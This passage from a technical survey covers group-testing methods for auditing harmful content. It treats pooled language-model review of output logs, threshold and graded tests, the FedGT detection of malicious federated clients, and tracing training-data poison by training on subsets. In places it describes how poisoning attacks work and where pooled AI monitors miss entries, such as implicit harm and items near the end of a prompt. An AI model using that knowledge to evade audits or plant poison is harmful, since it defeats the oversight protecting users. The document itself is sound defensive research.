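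For text, error tolerance adds to an already high token count. The 1,332-pool design uses about 18 billion tokens, over seven times as many as separate prompts, and its pools still hold about 13.5 million tokens each. A design with k = 2 is more practical. With e = 3, it needs 14 pools per entry and 14,126 pools in all, each of about 500,000 tokens, and it keeps 99.6% of harmful entries at a 5% miss rate. It still uses almost three times as many tokens as separate prompts.

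The auditor can also reduce misses with less compute by having the model read every entry twice, shuffling the entries into new batches for the second reading, and following up anything flagged in either. If each reading independently misses 5% of harmful entries, both miss only 0.25% of them. Two readings in batches of 20 take 1.2 billion tokens, about half as many as separate prompts without caching. The second reading helps because one flag is enough to keep an entry under suspicion, unlike in elimination, where one negative pool is enough to clear it.

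False alarms are another problem for very large pools. Suppose the model consistently mistakes one harmless entry in 10,000 for a harmful one. The corpus then has 100 such entries, which turn pools positive just as the ten harmful ones do, so the design has to handle 110 items instead of ten. About 38% of the remaining entries would stay on the list in the 992-pool design, and about 99% in the 1,332-pool design, which requires six negative pools to clear an entry.

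A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 is low. We calculated from Ghorbanpour and Fraser's figures for toxic comments that their three models wrongly flagged between 13% and 30% of harmless comments when reading them one at a time. Newer models are probably more accurate, but they will still sometimes disagree with the auditor's labels, because whether a comment is toxic is partly a matter of judgement.

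### When the same entry is missed every time

All the calculations for error-tolerant designs assume that misses are independent, meaning that if the model misses an entry in one pool, it is no more likely to miss it in the next. This assumption is reasonable for accidents such as a lost connection, but not when the entry itself is hard to recognise.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser's results suggest that many misses are of the second kind. Reading sentences one at a time, Qwen2.5 found 87% of the openly offensive ones but only 59% of the implicitly offensive ones. LLaMA-3 found 94% and 81%, respectively. Moving an implicit insult to a different pool doesn't make it more explicit, so the model is likely to miss it again.

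The same thing happens in medical testing. *Correlation Improves Group Testing* (Wan, Zhang and Frazier, 2021) describes earlier work on coronavirus samples in which pooling has the same effect as raising the test's detection limit. Dilution may push a sample with little virus below the limit in every pool of a given size, although a sample with plenty of virus remains detectable.

Suppose the model misses 10% of harmful entries in half of their pools and never misses the other 90%. The average miss rate is still 5%. But each difficult entry is missed in about 18 of its 36 pools, and the design allows only five misses, so its chance of staying on the list is less than one in 100,000. The auditor therefore finds 90% of the harmful entries instead of the 99% expected if misses were independent.

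More tolerance could recover these entries. With k = 3, a design that puts each entry in 60 pools can allow 39 misses, enough to keep about 99% of the difficult entries, but it needs 6,060 pools and about 12 times as many tokens as separate prompts. More tolerance cannot recover an entry that the model misses in every pool.

Some causes of repeated misses are easier to remove. Models tend to miss entries near the end of a prompt, so the auditor can shuffle each pool so that no entry is always last. Using different models or differently worded instructions for different pools may also help, provided they don't all lead to the same misses. Repeating the same prompt is less useful. Ghorbanpour and Fraser, for instance, ran their models at a setting that always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt should give the same answer.

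Grouping related entries is another option. Wan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that Dorfman's scheme detects more infections when each pool contains people who are likely to be infected together, such as members of a household. A strong sample makes the pool test positive, and the second round tests the weak samples individually. An auditor of output logs could similarly batch entries from one account, so that one obvious violation leads the model to check every other entry in the batch separately. This helps only if the less obvious violations tend to come from the same accounts as the obvious ones, and if the model can recognise them when it reads them alone.

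## Harm that comes in degrees or only in combination

The basic model treats every item as either harmful or harmless. This suits hashes, because a document has either changed or it hasn't. It suits a language model's output log less well, because the entries can range from slightly rude remarks to instructions for serious crimes, and some entries that look harmless on their own are dangerous in combination.

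Suppose each log entry has a harm score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as possible). A pooled test could respond to the highest score in the pool, the sum of the scores, or the number of entries that score above a threshold. The table compares three pools of 40 entries, with the threshold at 0.5.

| Pool | Highest score | Sum of scores | Entries above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 40 entries at 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0 |
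| B: one entry at 0.9, 39 at 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C: four entries at 0.49, 36 at 0 | 0.49 | 1.96 | 0 |

A sum test ranks pool A highest, although that pool contains nothing worse than a slightly rude remark. Adjusting the test's cut-off doesn't help, because any cut-off low enough to flag pool B also flags pool A. The sum suits an auditor who cares about total harm, such as forty mild insults aimed at one person, but it is a poor way to find the worst entries.

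If an auditor asks a language model how harmful a batch is, the answer could reflect any of the three measures, so the auditor should ask for a specific one, such as the score of the worst entry.

### Finding the worst entries with maximum tests

In *Tropical Group Testing*, Wang, Gabrys and Vardy (2022) proposed a model of this kind for coronavirus samples. A PCR machine copies the virus's genetic material in repeated cycles and reports how many cycles it took to detect the material. In a pool, the sample with the most virus largely determines that number.

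*Small error algorithms for tropical group testing* (Paligadu, Johnson and Aldridge, 2023) extends elimination to this model. For harm scores, the rule gives each entry the lowest result among its pools. If the tests are accurate, each result is the highest score in its pool, so the rule never understates an entry's harm.

With a cover-free design, the rule also gives the exact scores of the worst entries. The 992-pool design for a million items is cover-free for d = 10, so the auditor learns the ten highest scores exactly, however many mildly bad entries the log contains. Each of the eleven highest-scoring entries has at most ten others above it, so some pool contains that entry and none of the others above it. The highest score in that pool is the entry's own. Every other entry is in at least one pool with none of the top ten, so its estimate is no higher than the eleventh-highest score.

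Further down the list, the lowest-result rule can overrate weaker entries. If a strongly infected sample and a weakly infected one appear only in the same pool, the rule rates both as strongly infected. Paligadu and colleagues also describe a method that identifies some items with certainty. If only one item in a pool has an estimate equal to the pool's result, that item must have produced it. In simulations with 500 items, ten of them infected at five different levels, this method succeeded more often than its ordinary yes-or-no version. The lowest-result rule did about as well as ordinary elimination.

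PCR is closer to a sum test, because the virus from all the samples adds up. But viral loads span seven orders of magnitude, so it behaves like a maximum test. If the material doubles in each cycle, a sample detected ten cycles earlier than another contains 1,024 times as much virus, so the weaker one barely affects the result. Treating PCR as a maximum test is less accurate when the samples contain similar amounts of virus. Forty equal samples together would be detectable about 5.3 cycles earlier than one alone.

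A sum test would approximate a maximum test only if the scoring scale let one severe entry outweigh all the mild entries in its pool combined. Harm scores between 0 and 1 don't have enough range for that.

### Recovering scores from sums

If at most ten entries had scores above 0, the lowest-result rule would also work for sums. Each of those entries would be in a pool with none of the others, and that pool's sum would be the entry's own score. The rule fails when many other entries are mildly bad. If every other entry scored 0.05, those entries would add about 1,560 to the sum for each of the 992 pools, and replacing one of them with an entry that scored 0.9 would raise a pool's sum by only 0.85.

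Compressed sensing, which Ghosh and colleagues used to decode counts of harmful images, can allow for measurement errors and some small scores. It starts from the equation

y = Ax + e.

Here x is the list of n unknown scores, A is the matrix that shows which entries are in which pools, y is the list of pool sums, and e is the list of measurement errors. With fewer pools than entries, many lists of scores fit the same sums. *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* analyses a decoder that chooses the list consistent with the sums whose entries have the smallest total absolute value.

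This works only if different sparse lists, meaning lists with few non-zero scores, produce clearly different sums. For designs that put every entry in w pools, *On the construction of sparse matrices from expander graphs* (2018) gives the condition

(1 − 2ε)‖z‖₁ ≤ ‖Az‖₁ / w ≤ ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z, and ε is a number below ½. The condition must hold for every z with up to a certain number of non-zero entries. If z is the difference between two possible lists of scores, the left-hand inequality says that their pool sums can't be the same. *Combining geometry and combinatorics* (2008) shows that a design can meet this condition only if every small set of entries spreads over many different pools. Cover-free designs limit overlap for much the same reason.

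Even with a good design, the accuracy depends on the small scores. *Performance analysis of tail-minimization and the linear rate of convergence* (2025) gives an error bound with several terms. If the pool sums are exact, the part that remains is essentially

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ C · T / √k,

where x̂ is the decoder's estimate, T is the total of all scores outside the k largest, and C is a constant that depends on the design. The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Measurement errors add further terms, one of which also grows with T.

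Suppose ten entries in a log of a million score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. With k = 10, T is about 50,000 and the bound is about 15,800C. A decoder that always gave every entry a score of 0 would have an error of only about 50, so the guarantee is useless here.

To be sure of distinguishing an entry scored 0.9 from one scored 0, the auditor needs an error below 0.45. Even if C were 1, the other 999,990 scores would have to total less than about 1.4. Nearly all of them would therefore have to be almost exactly 0, which is not the case in a log full of mildly bad entries.

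If every mild entry scored exactly 0.05, the auditor could subtract that background from each sum and be left with ten non-zero scores. But real scores vary, and if they differed from 0.05 by an average of 0.02, the remainders would still total about 20,000. Counting more entries as large would reduce T but increase k, and compressed sensing typically needs a number of tests proportional to k log n (Soleymani and Javidi, 2025, *Learning to Ask*).

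A counting test avoids this background because its count leaves out everything below a threshold. To find k harmful entries among n, Soleymani and Javidi give a minimum of (2k / log k) log(n/k) counting tests when the auditor fixes all the pools in advance. For ten harmful entries in a million, that is about 100 tests. Choosing pools as results arrive could at best halve the number.

### Tests that need several harmful items

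Some tests detect harm only when a pool contains enough of it. A model might miss one rude remark in a batch but flag five, just as some poison works only in sufficient quantity. *Threshold Group Testing* (Damaschke, 2006) describes such tests with two numbers, l and u. A test is positive if the pool contains at least u harmful items, negative if it contains at most l, and can give either result in between. The gap, g = u − l − 1, is the number of in-between counts. An ordinary pooled test has l = 0, u = 1 and no gap.

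If u is 2 or more, testing items separately can miss all the harmful ones. Elimination also fails, because a negative pool may contain harmful items.

If there is no gap, the auditor can add u − 1 known harmful items to every pool. One more harmful item then makes the test positive, as in an ordinary pooled test. For auditors with no known examples, Damaschke shows how to find the first u harmful items, provided there are at least u to find. An auditor of a log will often have examples from earlier incidents, but they must affect the test as much as the unknown items do.

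If there is a gap between the thresholds l and u, exact identification may be impossible. Suppose l = 0 and u = 2, so a pool with one harmful item can test either way. If items 1, 2 and 3 are harmful, the results may be equally consistent with items 1, 2 and 4 being harmful, because swapping item 3 for item 4 changes the number of harmful items in a pool by at most one. A pool that must test negative has none and a pool that must test positive has at least two, so the swap cannot turn one into the other.

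More generally, Damaschke proves that if at least u + g items are harmful, the auditor can find a list that wrongly includes at most g items and misses at most g. No method can guarantee better. If only u − 1 items are harmful, all the tests may be negative, in which case the auditor learns nothing about which items are harmful.

This worst case assumes that the in-between results are as misleading as possible. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Threshold Group Testing* (2013) instead treats them as random, with a chance of a positive that rises steadily with the number of harmful items in the pool. Repeated tests can then distinguish item 3 from item 4 in the example, because a pool whose only harmful item is item 3 sometimes tests positive, while a pool with no harmful items never does.

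Guarantees for every possible set of up to d harmful items require many tests. *Improved encoding and decoding for non-adaptive threshold group testing* (Bui, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2019) cites a bound of order d^(g+2) log d log(n/d) tests, so each extra unit of the gap g multiplies the bound by d. For the case with no gap, the paper lists designs that need only about d² log(n/d) tests but have no decoding method. Its own designs are much faster to decode, but the number of tests they need grows roughly as d⁴, with additional logarithmic factors.

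### How many threshold tests are enough

Three papers from 2026 show that auditors need far fewer threshold tests if they can accept a small chance of error. All three assume that there is no gap, the test results are always correct, and the harmful items are a random set of known size.

Van der Hofstad, Müller and Riddlesden (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing*, study designs that put every item in the same number of randomly chosen pools. They calculate how many tests these designs need as the number of items grows. No decoding method succeeds reliably with fewer tests, although one can with slightly more. Their proof is complete for a threshold of 2, but for higher thresholds the claim that slightly more tests are enough depends on an unproved conjecture.

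When harmful items are rare, threshold testing takes no more tests than ordinary testing. For ten harmful documents in a million, the formula gives about 166 tests for either ordinary testing or a threshold of 2. The true number must be slightly higher, because the formula leaves out smaller terms and the counting minimum is 178. However, each threshold test pools about 168,000 documents instead of 69,000, which more than doubles the handling.

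When harmful items are more common, threshold testing can need fewer tests than ordinary testing. For 10,000 harmful documents in a million, the formula gives about 192,000 ordinary tests and 145,000 tests with a threshold of 2. Threshold testing uses larger pools, so each document is in more tests and has more chances to change a result. But van der Hofstad and colleagues find evidence that threshold testing becomes harder than ordinary testing if the share of harmful items stays fixed as the corpus grows.

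*Algorithms for Threshold Group Testing* (Coja-Oghlan, van der Hofstad and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical decoding method that needs the same number of tests and doesn't rely on the conjecture. The method uses a slightly different design and first identifies the harmful items in a small part of the corpus. It then works through the rest in order, using what it has already found, and finally corrects any mistakes. It is not yet known whether some other design could need fewer tests.

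In both papers, an item can appear in the same pool more than once, and each copy counts. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues note that if the threshold is three, putting three copies of each item in each of its pools makes one harmful item enough for a positive result. This may not work with text, because a language model could treat the copies as one repeated entry.

*Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds* (Tran, McMorrow and Scarlett, 2026) lets the auditor choose a different threshold for each test. Ordinary tests find nearly all the harmful items, and tests with high thresholds find the rest. The auditor can still fix every pool and threshold in advance. As the highest available threshold rises, the number of tests approaches the counting minimum, which is about 80,800 for 10,000 harmful documents in a million. Approaching this minimum currently requires a first step with no efficient decoding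 method, but the paper also gives a faster version that needs more tests.

An auditor could try to set a threshold by telling a language model to answer yes only if at least five entries are harmful. The theory assumes that the model follows this instruction exactly, never answering yes for four or no for five.

### Harm that exists only in combination

One log entry might explain how to obtain a chemical and another how to process it, with neither causing concern alone. *Non-Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hipergraph* (Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi, 2015) studies how to find such combinations when a pool tests positive if it contains every member of at least one harmful set. One application is finding chemicals that react only when mixed.

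Checking entries separately finds none of these sets. An ordinary cover-free design can also miss them, because it doesn't guarantee that the members of a set ever appear in the same pool. In the 992-pool design, about 35% of all pairs never appear together.

*Almost Optimal Cover-Free Families* (Bshouty and Gabizon, 2015) uses a more general condition. If there are at most h harmful sets, each with at most c members, then for any c items and any h others, the design must have a pool that contains all c items and none of the h others. An ordinary cover-free design is the case c = 1.

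Elimination then works on sets instead of single items. The auditor considers every set of up to c entries and clears it if some negative pool contains the whole set. A harmful set never appears whole in a negative pool, so the auditor never clears it.

Suppose a candidate set contains no complete harmful set. Then every harmful set has at least one member outside the candidate. Choosing one such member from each gives at most h entries, and some pool contains the whole candidate but none of these entries. That pool lacks a member of every harmful set, so it tests negative and clears the candidate. The remaining sets are the harmful ones and any larger sets that contain them, and the auditor can discard the larger sets. If one harmful set lies inside another, no test can reveal the larger one.

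A much weaker design would not always succeed. *On Multistage Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (2016) reports that any one-round plan that always succeeds must meet the same condition with h reduced by one, and must also meet it with c reduced by one.

For a fixed c, Bshouty and Gabizon give a design with on the order of (c + h)^(c+1) log n tests, which is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Each extra member in the harmful sets therefore multiplies the number of tests by roughly c + h.

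If a log of a million entries contains ten harmful pairs, each pool could contain a random sixth of the log. About 33,400 such pools are enough, by a counting argument like the one for ordinary random designs. Testing every pair separately would take about 500 billion tests, so pooling saves even more tests here than for single harmful entries.

But each of those pools would contain about 167,000 entries, or 83 million tokens at 500 tokens per entry. The model would also have to link two entries that are far apart in the prompt. A 1-million-token window holds just under 2,000 entries, which make about two million pairs. Reading every pair together at least once would take about 250,000 prompts and 250 billion tokens, a hundred times as many tokens as reading each entry in a separate prompt.

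An auditor who knows where the combinations are likely to occur could avoid most of this work. If the members of a harmful set usually come from the same account, and no account has more than about 2,000 entries, the auditor can put each account's entries in one prompt. The model then reads each entry only once, but it misses any combination spread across accounts.

Decoding can also take a lot of computation. Elimination has to check about 500 billion pairs, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ sets of three. Abasi and colleagues avoid this by finding a pool that contains only one harmful set and testing many smaller pools taken from it. An entry belongs to the set if every smaller pool that tests positive contains it. One version of their method needs close to the minimum number of tests.

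### Setting a cut-off

An auditor could avoid graded scores by choosing a cut-off, such as 0.5, and treating everything above it as harmful. This works well if the test result depends only on the worst entry in the pool. Mild entries then have no effect, and a cover-free design finds every entry above the cut-off as long as there are at most d of them.

Entries near the line cause more errors. If the model misses an entry at 0.55 in 10% of its pools, elimination with 31 pools per entry keeps it as a suspect only about 4% of the time, as with the text batches. Entries just below the line can cause false alarms, and enough false alarms would leave many harmless entries among the suspects.

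Two cut-offs describe this situation better than one. Damaschke suggested a similar approach for chemical samples, with one concentration that the test always detects and a lower one that it never detects, but left it for future work. For harm scores, suppose the model always detects an entry above 0.7, never detects one below 0.3, and may or may not detect one in between. The proof for cover-free designs still works if at most d entries score 0.3 or more. Elimination then keeps every entry above 0.7, clears every entry below 0.3, and may keep or clear those in between.

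The design must therefore allow for the borderline entries as well as the severe ones. With ten entries above 0.7 and 200 between 0.3 and 0.7, d must be 210. The polynomial construction then needs about 177,000 pools instead of 992, and each entry goes into 421 of them.

Choosing the cut-off also takes evidence. Decoders can return in-between values even when every item is either harmful or harmless. Grampurohit and colleagues use validation data with known answers to choose the cut-off that most often classifies every item in a set correctly. To do the same, a log auditor would need entries that people had already judged, including some borderline ones.

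A cut-off also misses harm that is mild but widespread, as in pool A. The auditor can measure that harm with a random sample. Scoring 10,000 random entries gives the average score of the whole log to within about 0.01, with 95% confidence, however the scores are distributed. But a sample that size would probably miss a small group of entries just below the 0.5 cut-off, such as the four at 0.49 in pool C, and the cut-off would miss them too.

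## Locating malicious contributors in federated training

In the cases so far, the auditor could examine any item alone and pooled items only to save work. In federated learning, the auditor may have to pool items to protect privacy. Several organisations, such as hospitals, train a model together without sharing their data. In each round, a central server sends the current model to every organisation, called a client. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, and the server averages the updates into a new model.

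An attacker can still sometimes reconstruct private training examples from an update, so many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose two clients have updates of 5 and 3 and a secret number of 40. The first sends 45 and the second sends −37. Neither number reveals the update behind it, but they add up to the correct total of 8. Real updates are long lists of numbers, and the clients use a different secret number for each entry.

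Secure aggregation also hides malicious clients. A client can damage the shared model by mislabelling its training data, and the server can't inspect individual updates to find out which client did it. Here the items under audit are the clients, and the server can test them only in pools.

### Groups from an error-correcting code

If the server receives only the sum of all clients' updates, it has one pool and can't identify which client is malicious. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the server the sums for several overlapping groups. In its main experiments, 15 clients form eight groups of four.

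They take the groups from the parity-check matrix of a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. Each row of such a matrix lists positions in a codeword that must together contain an even number of 1s. Here, each row lists the clients in one group. The standard matrix for a code of this size gives these groups:

| Group | Clients | Group | Clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 5 | 5, 6, 8, 12 |
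| 2 | 2, 3, 5, 9 | 6 | 6, 7, 9, 13 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 6, 10 | 7 | 7, 8, 10, 14 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 7, 11 | 8 | 8, 9, 11, 15 |

No two groups share more than one client, but the design is too small to be cover-free for two malicious clients. Each of the 15 clients would have to be in at least three groups, which takes 45 places, and eight groups of four have only 32. No decoding method could always identify three malicious clients either, because eight yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 256 cases and there are 455 ways to choose three clients from 15.

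### Testing and decoding

The server keeps 100 labelled images for testing. It measures how well each group's combined model classifies them, and summarises part of the model's final layer in a single number. It sorts the groups into clusters using these two measurements, because groups with the same number of malicious clients tend to produce similar models. The server marks the groups in the cluster with the best average performance as negative, and all other groups as positive.

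These tests are sometimes wrong. If an attack targets one class, the server measures performance on that class alone, and 100 random images from ten equally common classes include only about ten from the targeted class.

Elimination would handle such errors badly, so FedGT uses probabilities. The decoder first estimates the number of malicious clients from the number of negative groups. It then calculates how likely each client is to be malicious given all eight results, assuming each test is wrong 5% of the time.

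Suppose groups 1 and 2 test positive and the other six test negative. One random malicious client would leave exactly six groups clean 27% of the time, and two would do so 12% of the time, so the decoder estimates that there is one. Elimination would leave both client 1 and client 2 as suspects, but the decoder flags only client 2. If one client in 15 is malicious, client 2 acting alone is 14 times as likely as both acting together. It is also 19 times as likely as client 1 acting alone, which would require a false alarm in group 2.

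FedGT has two rules for flagging clients. The count rule flags as many clients as the decoder estimates to be malicious, starting with the most suspicious. The cut-off rule flags every client above a set level of suspicion, so it misses fewer malicious clients but flags more harmless ones. The server then continues training without the flagged clients, using ordinary secure aggregation for the rest.

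### What smaller groups cost in privacy

Smaller groups give clients less privacy but make a malicious client easier to notice, because it contributes a quarter of the total in a group of four but only a fifteenth in a group of 15. Groups of one would let the server test every client separately but with no privacy, while a single group of 15 would give the most privacy but no way to identify the malicious client.

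Overlaps can weaken privacy further. If one group contained clients 1 to 4 and another contained clients 1 to 5, the server could subtract the first total from the second and recover client 5's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that clients get the same privacy as under secure aggregation among r clients, where r is the smallest number of clients left in any combination of the group totals. For their eight groups, r is four, so the server cannot combine totals to isolate fewer than four clients.

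Earlier work reportedly found that combining even a few updates was an effective defence against reconstruction. Other research suggests that four clients may be too few. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) derived upper limits on how much a sum of updates can reveal about each client's data. According to *ACCESS-FL* (2024), those limits fall linearly as the number of clients grows, and the leakage measured in experiments rose with the number of training rounds. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), an attack on image models recovered meaningful information from summed updates. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) warns that this risk remains when the number of clients is not extremely large, as in most collaborations between organisations.

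### Attack success with and without FedGT

Xhemrishi and colleagues tested FedGT on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and pictures of skin lesions (ISIC2019), with up to five malicious clients out of 15. In the targeted attacks, malicious clients relabelled 1s as 7s, horses as deer, or melanomas as moles. In the untargeted attacks, they shifted every label to the next class. The server ran the group tests only once, in the first or fifth round.

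The main comparison was with robust federated aggregation (RFA), which replaces the average of the updates with an approximate geometric median that outliers affect less. RFA works under secure aggregation but doesn't identify the malicious contributors. It takes about three times as much communication as ordinary secure aggregation in every round, while FedGT takes about twice as much in the one round with group tests.

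The table shows how often the final model made the mistake the attackers wanted. The figures come from the preprint of *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023). The last column shows the results when the malicious contributors are known and the server excludes them.

| Data | Malicious clients | No defence | RFA | FedGT, count rule | FedGT, cut-off rule | Culprits known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
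| MNIST | 1 | 0.15% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| MNIST | 3 | 0.36% | 0.15% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| MNIST | 5 | 3.2% | 0.17% | 1.5% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 5.7% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 17.6% | 11.1% | 4.3% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 38.4% | 25.2% | 18.6% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| ISIC2019 | 1 | 25.4% | 23.3% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 21.7% |
| ISIC2019 | 3 | 30.5% | 29.3% | 18.7% | 19.1% | 21.3% |
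| ISIC2019 | 5 | 38.7% | 38.5% | 22.7% | 17.7% | 20.0% |

With five malicious clients, the cut-off rule stopped the targeted attacks best, but it also removed useful data. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.5%, down from 78.1% with no defence. On ISIC2019, average accuracy across the classes was 54.9%, lower than the 60.3% with no defence and the 61.4% with the count rule.

RFA did better against untargeted attacks, which make malicious updates stand out more. With five malicious clients, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49% with no defence, 79% with RFA, 72% with the count rule and 77% with the cut-off rule. On ISIC2019, where clients' data differed more, the count rule reached 55% and RFA 52%.

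Multi-Krum, another robust method, keeps updates that lie close to one another. It beat FedGT against the targeted attack on MNIST when there were at least three malicious clients, but did very poorly on CIFAR-10. Xhemrishi and colleagues also had to supply the true number of malicious clients, which a real server wouldn't know.

An error score measured identification directly, giving equal weight to missed malicious clients and falsely accused honest ones. In the targeted attacks, the count rule scored 8.1% to 8.8% on the three datasets, and the cut-off rule scored 10.5% to 19.8%. The group tests were wrong 5% of the time on MNIST, 9% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on ISIC2019. The untargeted attacks were easier to detect, with test error rates of 2% to 5%.

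The method also worked with 30 clients in 12 groups of six. With six malicious clients, the cut-off rule stopped the targeted attacks almost as well as if the malicious clients had been known.

### When every group is contaminated

A harmless client can be cleared only if some group tests negative. Xhemrishi and colleagues warn that FedGT flags every client if all the groups test positive. They therefore limit the number of malicious clients to five, the most for which random placement contaminates all eight groups no more than 20% of the time. For the groups listed above, we calculate that the probability of contaminating all eight is 0.7% with three malicious clients, 5.6% with four and 19% with five. If malicious clients could choose their places, three would be enough to contaminate every group, for example in places 3, 7 and 8.

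The test used in the experiments, however, can't return eight positive results, because it always treats the best-performing cluster as clean. If every group contains a malicious client, the test clears the least damaged groups, or all of them if they look alike, so the server would miss malicious clients rather than flag every client. A test that compared each group with a fixed standard could detect that all the groups were contaminated, but setting that standard requires knowing how well a clean model should perform at that stage of training.

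### Harmless clients with unusual data

On ISIC2019, FedGT often reduced the attack's success more than excluding exactly the malicious clients did. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that two clients had very unusual data, which could harm the model even without poisoning, and that FedGT sometimes removed them too. This helped against the attack, but it means a positive test shows only that a group's model performs worse or looks different. A hospital could be excluded just for having unusual patients.

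In *Detect & Score* (2025), Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, two of whom helped create FedGT, tried to improve its detection by testing in every round. They compared this version with a method based on *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2020), which scores clients by comparing the progress of the groups they belong to. The table gives results for 15 clients, five of them malicious. The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most of the malicious clients and accuses few others.

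| Data | FedGT, one round | FedGT, every round | Quality Inference, every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar clients | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, dissimilar clients | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| ISIC2019, dissimilar clients | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

Repeated testing made FedGT nearly perfect when clients had similar data, but helped much less when they didn't. It helped only when the groups changed between rounds, since new groups can separate clients that the old ones couldn't.

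But changing the groups may weaken privacy. Late in training, a client's model barely changes between rounds, so the server could combine totals from different rounds to isolate that model. *Private Retrieval, Computing and Learning* (2021) warned that secure aggregation protects clients only within a single round.

In *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) score clients without using small groups. Each client subtracts its own update from the total and measures how well the others' combined model performs. The server then scores each client from the other clients' reports. In tests with one malicious client among nine, this found the malicious client almost as reliably as a method with access to every client's update. However, a client can lower others' scores by reporting false measurements. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume that clients don't collude,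 a risky assumption when looking for attackers.

### Testing sources instead of documents

An auditor of a text corpus can also treat sources, such as websites or data vendors, as the items to test. This helps most when harmful documents come from few sources. If one vendor supplied all 250 poisoned documents in an attack like the one Souly and colleagues studied, the design would have to allow for one harmful item instead of 250.

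Suppose the million documents in the running example come from 1,000 sources of equal size. If at most ten sources contain harmful documents, the polynomial construction needs 352 pools, compared with 992 when documents are treated separately. If only one source does, 13 pools are enough. The auditor still has to put every document into several pools. With 352 pools, each document goes into 11 of them, and each pool holds about 31,000 documents.

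The result is also less precise. Ten flagged sources would contain 10,000 documents, of which perhaps only ten are harmful. The auditor could check each document separately or discard all 10,000, which is 1% of the corpus.

Experiments with 15 clients provide little evidence about finding a few harmful documents among millions. In the CIFAR-10 attack, each malicious client relabelled all its horse pictures, so a group of four with one malicious client had about a quarter of its horse pictures mislabelled. A source with one harmful document in a thousand would have a much weaker effect, and pooling it with many other sources would dilute that effect further.

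FedGT's decoding method doesn't scale to large designs either. It tracks every possible combination of group results, which means 256 for eight groups but 2⁹⁹² for 992 pools. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest approximate decoding for larger systems but haven't tested it.

FedGT also needs little computation to produce its group models, because the clients have already trained their own models and the server only combines them. An auditor who holds the whole corpus in one place would have to train a new model for each pool.

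## Training models on subsets of a corpus to locate poison

Some poison looks harmless even on careful inspection. For example, an attacker can change images too slightly for anyone to notice and leave their labels correct. An auditor can still look for the poison's effect by training a model on a subset of the corpus and checking whether the bad behaviour appears. The training run is the pooled test, with the subset as the pool.

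The auditor usually needs to know what behaviour to check for. In most of the work below, someone has already seen the model misbehave on a particular input and wants to find the training examples that caused it.

Testing documents one at a time does not work here. A model trained on a single document learns almost nothing, and training on everything except one document usually leaves the behaviour unchanged because the remaining poison is enough to cause it.

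### Estimating effects from random subsets

In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train many models on random subsets of the data and estimate the effect of every example at once. For each model, they draw a probability from a short list, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and include each example with that probability. They then score the model's misbehaviour from 0 to 1, for example by the probability it assigns to the attacker's chosen label for a misclassified image.

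They want to know each example's average marginal effect (AME), which is the average change in the score when example i joins a random subset S of the others:

AMEᵢ = E[U(S + i) − U(S)].

Here U(S) is the score of a model trained on S. If p is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the AME equals the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide credit for a joint result.

The subsets vary in size because an example's effect depends on how much other poison is present. In a test with 50 poisoned images among 50,000, Lin and colleagues could drop half the data at random without weakening the attack. The score rose from zero to one as the subsets grew from about 10% to 50% of the data, or from about five poisoned images to 25. Outside that range, adding one more poisoned image made almost no difference.

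Linear regression separates the effects of examples that share a subset. For each model, example i enters the regression as

xᵢ = 1 / (√v · p) if it is in the subset, and xᵢ = −1 / (√v · (1 − p)) if it is not,

where v is the average of 1 / (p(1 − p)) over the list of probabilities. For the four probabilities above, v is about 5.2. When p is 0.2, an included example therefore gets 2.19 and an excluded one gets −0.55.

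These values have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they are uncorrelated between examples. The best-fitting coefficient for example i is therefore the average product of xᵢ and the score. For any given p, the probabilities cancel in that average, leaving the difference between the mean score with the example and the mean score without it, divided by √v. Averaging this over the list of probabilities gives AMEᵢ/√v.

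Ordinary regression would need at least as many models as examples. Lin and colleagues avoid this with LASSO, the method used to decode the counts of harmful images. Its penalty favours explanations in which few examples have any effect.

If only k of the N examples have any effect, the error in the coefficients is at most a constant times √(k log N / M), where M is the number of models. To keep this bound fixed, M has to grow only in proportion to k log N.

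A final step reduces the number of wrongly flagged examples. Each example gets a decoy, a column of values drawn by the same rule but unrelated to what the models trained on, so any positive coefficient for a decoy is due to chance. In the main experiments, Lin and colleagues flag an example only if its coefficient exceeds its decoy's by more than any decoy's coefficient exceeds that of its example.

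### What the subset models found

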